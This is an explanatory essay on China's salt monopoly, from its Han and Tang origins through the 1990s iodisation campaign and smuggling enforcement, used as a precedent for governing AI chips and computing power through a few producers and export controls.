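# China's Salt Monopoly as a Precedent for Controlling AI Chips and Computing Power Through a Few Producers

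## What does it mean to enforce a rule through a chokepoint producer?

Under China's salt monopoly, the state controls who may make, move and sell edible salt. The Han dynasty set up the first version in the 110s BC, and for most of the next two thousand years the monopoly was one of the largest sources of imperial revenue. In the 1990s the government of the People's Republic rebuilt it, this time to make sure that household salt contained iodine. Iodine deficiency causes goitre (a swollen thyroid gland) and impairs brain development. The government placed the duty to supply iodized salt almost entirely on the firms that made and distributed salt, rather than on the people who ate it.

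The United States has taken a similar approach to AI chips, the processors that perform the large parallel calculations behind AI models. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending listed goods to certain buyers. Some researchers would go further and have chip makers, or the companies that run large data centres, enforce limits on computing power itself ("compute"). The salt monopoly can help judge these plans because it ran for decades under changing rules, and surveys recorded how well it worked.

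For both salt and AI chips, a chokepoint producer is one of a few firms that nearly all supply of a good must pass through, which lets a government enforce a rule there. Leakage is the share of a controlled good that reaches buyers outside the rules. Diversion, one cause of leakage, means moving a legally made or legally sold good to a forbidden buyer or use. An exempt category is a near-identical good that the rule does not cover, such as industrial salt in China or chips below the American performance limits.

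### The case for policing producers

In the mid-1990s, about 1.2 billion people in China ate salt, and *Fortification of salt with iodine* (Chen and Wu) lists 109 plants that made it. Checking whether salt meets a rule about its contents is far easier at 109 plants than in several hundred million kitchens.

*An Analysis of Combating Iodine Deficiency* (Goh 2001), a World Bank study, compares three countries that tried to iodise their salt in the 1990s. The Chinese state controlled production and distribution. In Madagascar, six large producers supplied about 80 percent of national consumption. Indonesia had one state company and more than 25,000 small salt farmers, who sold to middlemen. Madagascar had no iodised salt in 1992, but 98 percent of households had it in 1999. Between 1995 and 1999, the share of salt samples with an iodine content inside the official range rose from 30 to 81 percent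 in China, while the equivalent figure in Indonesia rose from 50 to 64 percent. A comparison of three countries cannot isolate the effect of producer numbers. Indonesia also suffered a financial crisis in those years, and its ministries had never settled who was responsible for enforcement. Goh thinks the number of producers and the unclear responsibility make each other worse, because having so many small producers makes it hard to hold anyone to account.

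The chokepoint in a trade can be somewhere other than the producers. Madagascar's small salt producers were scattered along a remote coast and mostly ignored the programme, so Goh suggested imposing the fines and confiscations on wholesalers, who were fewer and easier to find. Proposals to regulate cloud providers instead of chip makers follow the same logic.

Having only a few producers is not enough, though. Buyers must also lack an easy substitute, or they will go around the rule. Inspectors must be able to recognise the good and tell it apart from whatever the rule exempts. The producers also need a reason to comply, since a government gains little by regulating them instead of buyers if it has to watch every plant around the clock. Salt and AI chips meet these conditions to very different degrees.

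### Iodine and the salt trade

The body needs 100 to 150 micrograms of iodine a day, about a teaspoon over a lifetime. In many inland and mountainous regions, rain, floods and erosion have washed iodine out of the soil, and local food does not supply enough. Severe deficiency in pregnancy can cause cretinism in the child, which combines intellectual disability, deafness and short stature. Milder deficiency lowers intelligence across whole populations. *Eliminating Iodine Deficiency in China* (Sun, Codling et al., 2017) cites Chinese research in which children in deficient areas who received no supplements scored 12.45 IQ points lower on average than children with enough iodine. Surveys in the 1970s found nearly 35 million people with goitre and 250,000 with cretinism, according to the Chinese Medical Association's national guideline on iodine intake, *中国居民补碘指南* (2018).

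Health planners chose salt as the carrier because almost everyone eats it in steady amounts and relatively few places produce it. Iodine does not change the taste, and the Center for Global Development's *Preventing Iodine Deficiency Disease in China* estimates that adding it costs 2 to 7 cents per kilogram. But because the taste is the same, only a chemical test can distinguish iodised salt from plain salt. Customers don't notice when a trader sells them plain salt as iodised, and the harm may appear years later in a child. Educating the public does not solve this problem, because coverage, the share of households whose salt actually contains iodine, depends on supply. Goh found that people who knew about iodine deficiency were more willing to buy iodised salt, but found no significant link between that knowledge and coverage.

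The China National Salt Industry Corporation, a state-owned company, controlled supply by licensing the production, distribution and transport of edible salt and setting each province a yearly quota. Salt factories and provincial salt companies operated under it. Most of the factories were state-owned and short of money, while the provincial companies held local monopolies on wholesale trade and earned better margins. The provincial companies lost a profitable sale to every bag of illegal salt, so they cultivated the local police and spent heavily on hunting down unlicensed dealers. The finance ministry supplied the iodine compound free, which removed the factories' main temptation to skimp on it.

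Batson (2016), in *The salt monopoly and the purpose of state-owned enterprises*, sees a general pattern here, in which a government with weak regulators can tell a company it owns what to do instead of issuing rules.

The monopoly's main weakness was that people could get salt elsewhere. Industrial salt was sold on an open market, and in parts of the country people could gather their own. Sun and colleagues name four provinces with a history of low coverage (Hainan, Tibet, Qinghai and Xinjiang), and all four had raw salt nearby from the sea, lakes or rock.

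### From the reforms of the 1980s to 2017

China had been iodising salt in some areas badly affected by iodine deficiency since the 1950s. The market reforms of the 1980s let private manufacturers into the trade, and they flooded it with plain salt that was usually cheaper. Leslie Chang reported in a 2001 *Wall Street Journal* article, much of which Batson reproduces, that consumption of iodised salt in the north-western province of Gansu fell from 90 percent to just over 60 percent in the two years to 1991. A regulation of March 1990 had already put salt production and sale under state management, but evidently did not stop the trade. Down To Earth's *Less iodine lowers IQs* (June 1993) carried reports that some Chinese manufacturers were selling industrial rock salt as iodised salt to escape taxes.

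The state cracked down only after loose control had allowed the first great wave of smuggled plain salt. On 23 August 1994 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered that iodisation be compulsory nationwide from 1 October. *China's Salt Monopoly* (Viard 2014) recounts that in the same year the government created a dedicated salt police, which at one point had 25,000 officers. The state closed hundreds of private producers, merged the rest into large firms and, in May 1996, issued detailed rules for the edible-salt monopoly. The tighter monopoly also tempted people to sell salt illegally, because they could profit by undercutting the high official prices.

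National coverage then rose from 80 percent in 1995 to 94 percent in 1999. The police can't be credited with the whole rise, because the government and the World Bank also paid for new iodising and packaging equipment across the industry in those years. Nor is the 1995 figure a baseline, since compulsory iodisation had already begun by the time of that survey. Although the system relied on a small number of producers, it also needed a very large inspectorate.

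China partly liberalised its salt market in 2017. From 1 January, firms could set their own factory, wholesale and retail prices, which Xinhua's *China to remove 2,000-year-old price control over salt market* (2016) presented as the end of the state monopoly. Producers could also sell directly, and wholesalers could trade across provincial borders. But the reform plan, as summarised in the State Council's *China's salt industry reform approved for market vitality* (2016), halted approvals of new salt businesses. The State Council's revised monopoly rules of December 2017, *食盐专营办法* (2017), still reserve production and wholesale trade in edible salt for designated firms.

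### AI chips and the chain that produces them

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training a modern AI model (building it from data) and running it both require this. A developer of the most advanced models may need thousands of these chips, linked together in one data centre.

The supply chain for AI chips starts with machine makers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, run these machines. Most of the designs come from the American company Nvidia, which orders the chips and sells the finished product. Specialised firms supply fast memory, and a packaging plant joins memory and processor into a single unit. Server builders install these units in servers and sell them to data-centre owners, including cloud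 providers, which rent out computing power over a network. A cloud provider's customer can use thousands of chips without possessing any, which is known as remote access. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each link is and found that concentration rises steeply from the cloud back to the machine makers.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is unusually easy to govern. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. A seller can withhold a chip, but nobody can withhold an algorithm once it is published. Computing power is also easy to count, and few firms can supply it. Chips look easier to control than salt on most of these points, since anyone with a shallow pond and some sunshine can produce salt. Lawmakers had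 to create China's salt chokepoint by licensing some producers and closing others, while the chip chokepoint exists because chips are so difficult to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods for international AI agreements, assesses that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today.

That advantage may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that relies on monitoring chip production, concedes that a domestic supply chain is emerging in China. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to protect concentration as an asset through export controls on chip-making equipment. The exempt category also matters more as ordinary chips improve. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, control at the factory weakens as regulators lower the performance threshold for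 regulated chips, because less powerful chips are easier to make in secret.

Chip producers have a weaker motive to enforce the rules than salt producers did. A provincial salt company protected its own profits when it reported a smuggler, whereas a chip designer loses a sale when it turns away a suspicious customer, and does so mainly because it fears penalties. Washington also cannot simply give these firms orders in Batson's sense, because it does not own them and several of the most important ones are foreign.

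### Revenue, quality and denial

Governments have used chokepoints for three aims that discussions of "control" often merge. The imperial salt monopoly existed chiefly to raise revenue. The salt monopoly of the 1990s was meant to guarantee quality, although it had to stay profitable to do so. Chip export controls are meant to keep chips from particular buyers.

What counts as leakage depends on a rule's aim. Goh reports that unauthorised salt made up about 10 percent of the Chinese market in 1998, but that more than half of it contained iodine, partly because smugglers iodised their salt to avoid detection. Leakage was therefore about 10 percent for tax purposes but below 5 percent for health purposes, plus whatever raw salt people gathered for themselves.

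Salt and chip rules also differ in who wants them to succeed. A family that buys fake iodised salt is harmed by it and will probably report the seller if it finds out. When a forbidden buyer obtains an AI chip, buyer and seller both get what they wanted, so neither has a reason to report the sale. A low leakage rate is also less reassuring for chips. If 94 percent of households have iodised salt, those households are protected whatever happens to the rest. But the few percent of chips that leak may all go to one buyer, who can link them into a cluster large enough to matter.

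Denying a good to certain buyers depends on knowing where it goes after its first sale, which a factory inspection cannot reveal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American export controls on AI chips assume someone can verify the final user, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power. It found that, as of April 2026, the controls themselves provided none of these abilities. Most of the near-term remedies in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rely on documents or materials that exporters and chip owners supply and could falsify. The argument for them is that several imperfect checks together make cheating harder.

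Compute licensing would regulate use, whoever the buyer was, by requiring permission to use more than a set amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving out small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, which would create another exempt category. A licensing authority might also need to know what a chip is doing, such as whether it is training a new model or running an existing one, and *The Closing Window* describes the tools for this as still prototypes. The salt trade's closest equivalent to a rule about use was the line between industrial and edible salt. A chemical works could buy industrial salt freely, but a grocer could not sell it as food. In Suzhou, legal sales of iodised salt fell when traders brought in industrial salt from neighbouring Shanghai and sold it for the table.

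## How did imperial China control salt at its source, and how much escaped?

Later salt monopolies rested on an argument in the *Guanzi*, an early Chinese treatise on statecraft. Subjects will protest at a poll tax, but everyone needs salt, so a ruler who controls the supply can raise the price slightly and collect a fortune. *Salt and State* (Chien, 2004) translates the conclusion as "the people will be unable to escape it". The Han monopoly, which Emperor Wu set up in 119 BC to pay for his wars, put officials in charge of production, transport and sale. At a court debate in 81 BC, Confucian scholars attacked the monopoly as a burden on the poor, but the treasury depended on the revenue. After the Han fell, no government managed to run a nationwide salt monopoly for centuries, and the Tang dynasty, founded in 618, did not try at first.

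### Liu Yan's system

In 755 the general An Lushan rebelled, and the Tang government lost much of its ordinary tax income. Yan Zhenqing, a prefect in the north-east who was running out of money to fight the rebels, took control of the salt from one coastal district and sold it at a fixed price through agents along the Yellow River. Hino's *Government Monopoly on Salt in T'ang* traces the dynasty's monopoly to this scheme. Diwu Qi, an official who had seen it work, took the idea to court and in 758 set up a version for the whole state. Salt makers had to register and sell all their salt to the government, which excused them from labour service. Officials paid them 10 copper coins for a *dou* (about six litres), added a tax of 100 coins and sold the salt to the public for 110.

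Diwu Qi's officials had to handle the salt all the way to the customer. Liu Yan, who succeeded him in the eastern half of the empire, ended the state's role at the wholesale stage. Salt makers still sold their whole output to the state, now at fourteen agencies, nearly all on the coast. The agencies stored the salt and sold it, with the tax included in the price, to registered merchants, who could resell it anywhere at whatever price they could get. Liu withdrew the salt officials from every prefecture and county that produced no salt, because he believed that more officials meant more trouble for the people who had to deal with them. Chien dates the change from 760, when Liu first became salt commissioner. Hino argues for 765, since neither of Liu's earlier terms in the post lasted more than a year and a half.

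The system suited a government that had lost control of much of the country. After a revolt in 776, nearly twenty of the thirty or so prefectures in Henan, on the lower Yellow River, stopped sending direct taxes to the capital, but the court kept collecting salt revenue from the region.

Liu had done away with inspectors in the places where people ate salt, but Hino's evidence suggests that he still needed them on the roads and canals leading there from the salt fields. He set up thirteen patrol offices, most of them along the Grand Canal, the main route between the salt coast and the capital. Their first duty was to catch illicit sellers, who often travelled in armed bands. They also stopped provincial governors from charging tolls on salt boats or adding surcharges of their own. In remote districts, where merchants might not bother to go or might overcharge, Liu kept stocks of state salt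 and released them whenever the price rose.

The state also did not collect all its money at the source. The New Tang History reports that the fourteen agencies brought in a little over a million strings of coins a year (a string held 1,000), but that total salt revenue was more than six million by 779. Hino infers from the difference that the state itself sold a good deal of salt far from the coast.

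The revenue figures also give a rough idea of how much salt had been escaping. The monopoly in the east brought in about 400,000 strings a year before Liu's reform, 600,000 in its first year, and over six million at the end of his time in office, which was more than half of the central government's income. By Hino's account the tax stayed at 100 coins per *dou* throughout, so these revenues would represent tax on 6 million *dou* in the first year and over 60 million at the end. Salt consumption did not grow tenfold in those fifteen years. Much of the increase must have come either from salt that had previously avoided the tax or from the profits that Liu's offices made by trading in grain and other goods, but the figures do not separate the two. The record itself also calls for some caution, because Hino thinks part of it goes back to a subordinate whom Liu strongly favoured.

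In 780 a new chief councillor had Liu executed. Provincial governors took over the salt administration in their regions, and the court raised the price to 310 coins a *dou* in 788 and later to 370. Chien notes that salt makers' pay stayed fixed while the tax rose. If they still received 10 coins, anyone who could get a *dou* past the agencies could sell it for up to 37 times what it cost. This price gap supported bandits and rebels for the rest of the dynasty, including Huang Chao, a former salt trader whose rebellion nearly destroyed it.

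### The price spiral

The Song dynasty (960–1279) relied on salt even more heavily, drawing over half of its cash income from the monopoly. Chien finds that salt makers and merchants both evaded the rules at great cost to the government, but that its own officials broke them most flagrantly. After the dynasty lost the north in 1127, the court kept issuing harsher laws against private salt. Liang's *南宋政府的私鹽防治* (2006) describes new inspection units, rewards and penalties for the officials who ran them, and neighbourhood groups that helped with arrests, but the trade continued. Some officials tried instead to remove the reasons for it, by changing prices and supply routes or by improving the lives of salt makers, and some local governments taxed private salt and let the trade go on. As money ran short towards the end of the dynasty, the court tightened enforcement again, and serious unrest followed.

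The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) tried to fix the problem by controlling the producers. Officials registered certain families as hereditary salt households, which could not move or change occupation and owed the state a yearly quota of salt, at first a little over 3,000 catties (nearly two tonnes). In the early decades, the households had to boil seawater together on large iron pans that the government supplied, while salt patrols watched. Officials could use the number of pans and the amount of fuel a group had used to work out how much salt it should hand over.

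The arrangement depended on the patrols, who could make more money by helping the households smuggle salt than by catching them. They let the salt out and shared the proceeds. The households had good reason to cooperate. The state had promised to pay them, first in rice and later in paper money, but Lv, in *Government Withdrawing and Merchants Entering*, finds that these payments had almost ceased well before 1617, when officials settled that merchants should pay the salt makers instead. By then the state had also lost the check that its iron pans had provided. Some time after the mid-sixteenth century, the salt administration could no longer afford to replace the pans and reluctantly let merchants provide smaller cauldrons. Families began boiling salt at home, where nobody could count it.

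Smuggling then pushed up the tax on legal salt, which encouraged more smuggling. As a hypothetical example, suppose a district owes the treasury 90 million coins and expects to sell 900,000 bags of salt, so each bag carries 100 coins of tax. If smugglers, who pay no tax, take a third of the customers, officials can only raise the 90 million by putting 150 coins on each of the remaining 600,000 bags. The smugglers' advantage grows by half, more customers leave, and the officials have to raise the price again. Ming officials with quotas to meet raised prices in this way in the sixteenth century, and each increase gave the salt households another reason to sell to smugglers.

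Salt smuggling also disrupted the army's food supply. Ming governments had paid merchants for delivering grain to frontier garrisons with certificates for state salt. When contraband pushed inland prices too low for merchants to profit from official salt, the certificates lost their value to them and the garrisons ran short of grain. Salt that officials had impounded for unpaid tax lay unsold in heaps. Officials estimated that two-thirds of all the salt in Lianghuai, the region around the mouth of the Huai River and the country's most important salt district, was contraband, according to the historian Ray Huang in *The Cambridge History of China*.

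The Qing dynasty (1644–1912) inherited the problem and went back to monitoring producers. In 1728 two senior officials proposed grouping Lianghuai salt households in tens. Each household would answer for the others and be expected to report private salt. *清代两淮盐场的灶户保甲及其与州县保甲之别* (2021), a study of these groups, traces their decline and concludes that collective punishment was harsh but not strictly enforced. A family that reported its neighbour risked being punished too.

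### How good are the smuggling estimates?

The two-thirds figure and the usual view that smuggled salt outsold official salt in the early nineteenth century are both estimates. Officials knew how much salt they had recorded but could only guess at the rest, for example from how far sales fell short of the quota, and anyone who missed a quota had an obvious reason to blame smugglers. Modern surveys of iodised salt avoid this problem because surveyors collected salt from households and tested it.

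The Qing also divided the empire into eleven salt zones, and salt that was legal in one became contraband when it crossed into another. Huang Guoxin's *清代「淮粵之爭」中的邊界* (2005) studies a long quarrel between Lianghuai and Liangguang, a neighbouring zone in the far south. Lianghuai officials blamed Liangguang merchants for bringing salt over the boundary, which they said hurt Lianghuai's sales and left it short of tax. The government may already have taxed this diverted salt, so a figure that combines it with salt sold secretly from a family's cauldron can overstate what the treasury lost.

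The estimates are therefore best read as evidence that leakage was very large and that officials knew it, not as measurements. The Qing court's conclusion by 1830 that Lianghuai needed rebuilding supports this reading, because governments don't usually rebuild their second-largest source of revenue over minor leakage.

### Tao Zhu's reform

By then some 200 merchant families in Yangzhou held the rights to Lianghuai salt, many of them by inheritance. Ho (1999), in *扬州盐商*, counts them among the richest businessmen in China and attributes their wealth to their state-granted monopoly. By the early nineteenth century they could no longer deliver the amounts they had contracted for. They raised prices to protect their profits, and smugglers supplied the customers who would not pay the higher prices.

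In 1832 Tao Zhu, the official in charge of Lianghuai, abolished the hereditary franchises in Huaibei, the part of the region north of the Huai River. Any merchant of good standing could now buy a certificate for a large or small quantity of salt, pay the tax on it and sell it where he wished. He could also sell the certificate to someone else. Like Liu Yan, Tao wanted to raise revenue, and he too collected the money early and left the selling to merchants, but he let in far more of them. Saeki's *明代の票法* links the reform to the financial distress of the Qing state in the years around the Opium War, and shows that Ming officials had already sold salt by ticket in some places.

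Many of the newcomers had been smugglers. *The Governance Logic of Salt Trade Liberalization Reforms in the Mid-Qing Dynasty* (Han 2022) finds that the reform turned them into legal merchants and gave work to some of the growing number of men without land or jobs. Revenue also improved, and other districts later copied the method.

A similar reform failed in Hedong, an inland salt district in the north, where the government folded the salt tax into the land tax and freed the trade. Revenue rose at first, as it did in Huaibei, but Mongolian smuggling gangs then flooded the district and the government had to abandon the experiment. Han explains the difference mainly by the price gap that existed before each reform. Freeing the trade cut the profit from smuggling in Huaibei but sharply increased it in Hedong. Huaibei also had more vagrants who could take up legal trade. Two districts are a small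 sample, and they differed in other ways, but the comparison is evidence against any simple rule that opening a market will shrink the black market. This matters for the argument that legal chip sales can undercut smugglers.

In the short run, Tao's reform did not deliver the salt and revenue he had promised, and he had to retire. The open market he created did not last. During the Taiping civil war (1850–64), rebels took control of the Yangtze and cut the provinces of Hubei and Hunan off from the salt of Huainan, the southern half of Lianghuai. The government let in salt from Sichuan, further up the river, as an emergency measure. According to Saeki's *清代淮南塩販路の争奪について*, the government could not shut that salt out again after the war because Sichuan's producers had expanded and taken on large numbers of homeless migrants, who might revolt if they lost their jobs, and because the armies in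 Hubei and Hunan had come to depend on the tax on Sichuan salt.

Zeng Guofan, the general who rebuilt the Lianghuai system after the war, turned to big merchants for a steady income to support his troops. He kept the certificates but made them work much like the old franchises. Wang (2016), in *从民间文献看晚清的两淮盐政史*, uses one merchant family's papers to show how close merchants and officials had become. One member of the family, Cheng Huansheng, served as the region's salt commissioner, and Wang thinks the two groups now colluded more brazenly than they had in the eighteenth century.

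Control of salt remained a patchwork after the empire ended. From 1913 a joint Chinese and foreign Salt Administration collected the salt tax, chiefly to repay foreign loans, but after 1922 provincial commanders kept much of the money. The People's Republic founded the China National Salt Industry Corporation in February 1950 and gradually drove the private salt companies out of business.

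## How did the modern salt monopoly respond to smuggling after the reforms of the 1980s?

Under the People's Republic, the China National Salt Industry Corporation controlled salt production, prices and distribution. About 100 companies held its production permits, according to Asia Times. By the 2010s, salt brought in only 0.04 percent of government income. In the 1950s, the state also used its control to make iodised salt compulsory in the areas worst affected by iodine deficiency. The rest of the country continued to eat plain salt, and Goh notes that the rule was difficult to enforce.

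The reforms of the 1980s made enforcement even harder because private producers could now sell plain salt in the same markets. Some of that decade's illegal trade began at the salt fields. *Chinese Executed for Killing Tax Inspector*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times report, describes three men who tried to take 2.3 tons of salt from a field in Fujian by tractor. Tax officials at a nearby inspection post ordered them to stop, a fight broke out, and one official died when he was pushed off the tractor. The officials were protecting the salt tax, and the case did not involve iodine.

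Nobody knows how much of the market the monopoly lost. Accounts of the period often repeat that it supplied only 20 percent of the salt in Ningxia, a small region next to Gansu, but that claim has no confirmed original source. The closest figure in Goh's study is for 1995, when 22 percent of Ningxia's salt contained between 20 and 60 parts per million (ppm) of iodine, the official range. The median iodine content of Ningxia's iodised salt was 19 ppm, so at most half of the iodised salt was inside that range, and at least 44 percent of all salt must have been iodised. The 22 percent therefore cannot stand in for the monopoly's market share. The calculation does not disprove the 20 percent claim, because illegal dealers may have sold some of the iodised salt and the monopoly may have been weaker a few years earlier.

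### The laws of 1994 and 1996

The government had reasons besides smuggling to tighten its control. In 1990 the World Summit for Children set the goal of eliminating iodine deficiency by 2000, and in 1993 China launched a national programme to meet it. Sun and colleagues attribute the decision largely to Zhu Rongji, a vice premier and economist who worried that iodine deficiency was harming the country's development. The Center for Global Development adds that research on milder deficiency alarmed officials because it seemed to threaten the one-child policy, under which each child's health mattered more.

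The regulation of August 1994 required iodine in all edible salt, including salt for food factories and animals. Until then, only some districts had required iodine, so an inspector who found plain salt for sale also had to know the local rule. From October 1994, it was illegal for grocers to sell plain salt almost anywhere in the country, and a chemical test was enough to prove a violation. The regulation did not cover industrial salt.

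The regulation also put health officials in charge of inspecting the salt and the salt administration in charge of its manufacture and sale. Because salt lost iodine on its way from factory to home, the standards set a separate minimum for each stage. According to Sun and colleagues, the minimum was 40 milligrams of iodine per kilogram (40 ppm) when the salt left the factory, 30 in the shop and 20 in the home. Chen and Wu give 30 for the factory and 25 for the shop, but agree on 20 for the home.

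The edible-salt monopoly rules of May 1996 then used the corporation's licences, transport permits and provincial quotas to tighten control over everyone who handled the salt. Manufacturers could not distribute salt themselves, and wholesalers had to stay inside designated territories. Both restrictions were still in force just before the 2017 reform, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2016).

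Each of these requirements closed off a different way of cheating. Under the quota, a factory had no legal surplus to sell on the side. Inspectors who stopped a lorry did not have to find out who had made the salt, because a driver without a transport permit was breaking the law. Tang officials had watched the canals for much the same reason.

The government also set a higher price for good-quality iodised salt to help pay for new equipment. The Center for Global Development puts the increase at less than 1 percent of a household's budget. Even so, the increase widened the price gap that illegal dealers exploited.

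### Who were the salt police?

The claim that China had 25,000 salt police spread at least partly through a 2014 article by Viard, which said the force was that large "at one point" and referred readers to another article but gave no date. Quartz's *The world's oldest monopoly is finally coming to an end* then reported "more than 25,000" officers and credited Viard. The number is plausible, since it would mean about one officer for every 48,000 people, or roughly nine for each of China's counties.

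It would also mean more than 200 officers for each of the 109 salt plants that Chen and Wu list. The plants can't have needed that many. In Sun and colleagues' view, outside inspection of producers received the least attention of any part of the programme, because licensed firms did not compete with each other and received their iodine free. Most of the officers must have been looking for salt that had never passed through a licensed plant or had left one illegally. In Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, inspectors sampled salt every day in shops, restaurants, hotels and homes, and Goh reports that they caught illegal dealers within two months of starting business. This account comes from Goh's interviews with the salt corporation and its provincial counterparts, which had every reason to describe the crackdown as a success.

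Viard does not say which ministry the "salt police" answered to, though the name suggests a national force under one command. In two court cases, local salt bureaus did the enforcing. Ding (2011), in *Xiamen Yinglu Feedstuff Factory v. Salt Administrative Bureau*, summarises a dispute from 1999, when the bureau in the port of Xiamen moved to penalise an animal-feed factory for carrying private salt. The factory refused to sign the notice, and the case went to a district court. The Allard School of Law's *Fengxiang Trade Ltd. Shanghai v Salt Administrative Bureau, Shanghai* summarises the case of a company that brought industrial salt to Shanghai by rail in May 2001. Bureau officials at the station found that the company lacked a licence required by the city's own salt rules. Industrial salt had an open market in China as a whole, so Shanghai was policing a category that the national monopoly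 exempted.

These bureaus worked closely with the companies whose sales they protected. The Macau Daily Times describes government planners and salt manufacturers as working "hand in hand", with special police shutting down private producers. Goh found that the provincial salt companies also paid for much of the hunt for illegal dealers. This evidence suggests that the salt police were mainly local inspectors who were attached to salt bureaus and could call on the ordinary police. If so, the total of 25,000 is a sum over many local offices.

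### What the surveys found

The health ministry surveyed salt and schoolchildren across the country in 1995, 1997 and 1999. Goh gives these results:

| | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with iodised salt | 80.2% | 90.2% | 93.9% |
| Salt that was adequately iodised (20–60 ppm) | 29.7% | 69.0% | 80.6% |
| Median iodine content | 16.2 ppm | 37.0 ppm | 42.3 ppm |
| Children aged 8–10 with goitre | 20.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% |

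The starting point is less certain than the table suggests. Goh's 1995 figure for salt with at least 20 ppm of iodine, with no upper limit, is 39.9 percent. Zhao and van der Haar (2004), in *Progress in Salt Iodization and Improved Iodine Nutrition in China, 1995–99*, give 43.1 percent from provincial surveys in the same year, and Chen and Wu report 51 percent from a health ministry survey after one year of compulsory iodisation. Goh gives 89 percent for 1999, as do Zhao and van der Haar. The improvement was large on any of these figures, but its size varies by about 11 percentage points depending on which starting figure is used.

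Factories also began to add too much iodine. *Effect of salt reduction on iodine status*, a later study of families in northern China, reports that the 1995 standard set a minimum but no maximum, so most producers added more than 40 ppm. They received the iodine free and could get into trouble only for adding too little. The government soon set a maximum of 60 ppm. By 1999, according to Zhao and van der Haar, children in 13 provinces had a median of at least 300 micrograms of iodine per litre of urine, when the healthy range for a population is 100 to 200.

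### Police, factories and capsules

Most of the improvement in Chinese salt came from better dosing. Between 1995 and 1999, the share of iodised salt within the official range rose from 37 to 86 percent, while the share of salt that was iodised at all rose from 80.2 to 93.9 percent. Better dosing alone would have raised the share of all salt that was adequately iodised from 30 to 69 percent, whereas wider coverage alone would have raised it to only 35 percent.

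The police mainly affected whether families bought licensed salt, while the iodine dose depended more on the factory and the packaging. Most plants sprayed iodine onto the salt at high temperatures, which destroyed some of the iodine, and more escaped in storage. In the worst conditions Chen and Wu describe, salt lost half its iodine in 12 weeks, and it normally spent about four months in storage before it was sold. At that rate, salt that left the plant with 40 ppm of iodine would have had about 15 ppm when a family bought it, so even licensed salt could provide too little.

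All 109 plants received new equipment in 1996, and better packaging followed by the end of 1997. The Center for Global Development counts 147 new retail packaging centres. These upgrades coincided with the biggest improvement in the surveys, when the share of salt with at least 20 ppm of iodine doubled between 1995 and 1997. But the monopoly rules of May 1996 took effect in the same period, so the timing alone can't show how much the upgrades and the rules each contributed.

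A study in Shandong province from before iodisation became compulsory suggests that enforcement was also needed beyond the factory. Chen and Wu cite its results, apparently the share of salt that met the standard, as 75 percent at the plant, 49 percent in county warehouses and 8 percent in local markets. Some iodine must have escaped in storage, but the sharpest fall came between the warehouse and the market, where traders could most easily replace iodised salt with something cheaper, which better machines would not have prevented.

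The fall in goitre is even harder to credit to the salt police. Health workers also gave out capsules of iodised oil until 1998, and Goh attributes the earlier improvement to both capsules and salt. Of the 11.6-point fall in the goitre rate between 1995 and 1999, 9.5 points came before 1997, while the capsules were still in use. The rates are also imprecise, because examiners diagnosed goitre by feeling children's necks. In Beijing the recorded rate rose from 0.8 to 8.6 percent between 1995 and 1997 even though the share of adequately iodised salt there doubled, so at least part of the rise was probably measurement error.

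Goh compared provinces over the three surveys and found that a rise of one percentage point in adequately iodised salt went with a fall of about 0.2 points in goitre. At that rate, better salt would explain about 10 points of the 11.6-point fall in goitre. But the calculation does not control for the year, so its estimate for salt includes the effects of anything else that improved at the same time, including the effect of the capsules. It also explains only about a quarter of the variation in goitre between provinces and years.

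Publicity may have had more effect on officials than on shoppers. In southern Guangxi, the authorities arranged to sell iodised salt directly to remote villages. When a new governor took over, the sales stopped and signs of iodine deficiency returned. After health officials explained the problem to him, the sales resumed and the trend reversed. In counties along the borders of Shandong, Henan and Hebei, local governments tolerated smuggling until salt officials publicised it on television and in newspapers. The national law stayed the same, so the difference in both places came from whether local leaders acted on it.

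Money mattered too. Sun and colleagues put the budget for the first phase of the programme at 152 million dollars, of which the World Bank provided 27 million and Chinese sources most of the rest. The Bank's review, *China - Iodine Deficiency Disorders Control Project*, lists strong political support and the modernisation of the industry among the reasons for the project's success. The Bank was judging its own project, but its explanation fits the survey results.

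The police may still have helped, since without them cheap plain salt might have displaced iodised salt again, as it did in Gansu around 1990. But the surveys did not compare places with more and fewer inspectors, so how much the police contributed remains unknown.

### Indonesia and Madagascar

Goh's comparison of China with Indonesia and Madagascar comes closest to testing whether having few producers helped. In 1995, 80 percent of Chinese households and 78 percent of Indonesian households had iodised salt. Over the next four years, coverage rose by 14 percentage points in China and by three in Indonesia. Figures for adequately iodised salt are less comparable, because Indonesia required 30 to 80 ppm.

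Indonesia had something like a chokepoint. Middlemen bought salt from farmers and supplied about 300 processing firms, 11 of which had half the capacity. But salt farming paid less than unskilled labour, and the middlemen usually bought on credit. A farmer who needed cash could sell raw salt at market, keep the middleman's margin and be paid immediately. Processors also changed their brand names and packaging to avoid iodising their salt. The law allowed the government to cancel a processor's licence after three warnings, but officials did not enforce it effectively.

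Indonesia's history also offers some support for controlling producers. The Dutch colonial government began iodising salt there in 1927, and iodisation ended in 1945 along with the salt monopoly. But the country was also emerging from Japanese occupation and entering a war of independence, so the end of the monopoly may not have been the only reason iodisation stopped.

Madagascar succeeded in iodising its salt without a monopoly or a salt police. One company, partly owned by the state, made more than 40 percent of the salt, and four medium-sized firms made another 35 percent. (Goh's summary gives slightly different figures, with six large producers making 80 percent.) The government provided free iodine and leased out the equipment to add it. Iodised salt reached the shops by December 1995, and 83 percent of households had it in 1996. The larger firms complied voluntarily, partly to protect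 their market share from competitors.

Comparing producers within Madagascar is in some ways a better test than comparing countries. The small producers in Toliary, in the south-west, had the same government and the same free iodine as the large firms, but most of their salt was not iodised. They also had other handicaps. They shared seven iodising machines, nobody had much reason to repair a shared machine, and their salt was often wet and dirty.

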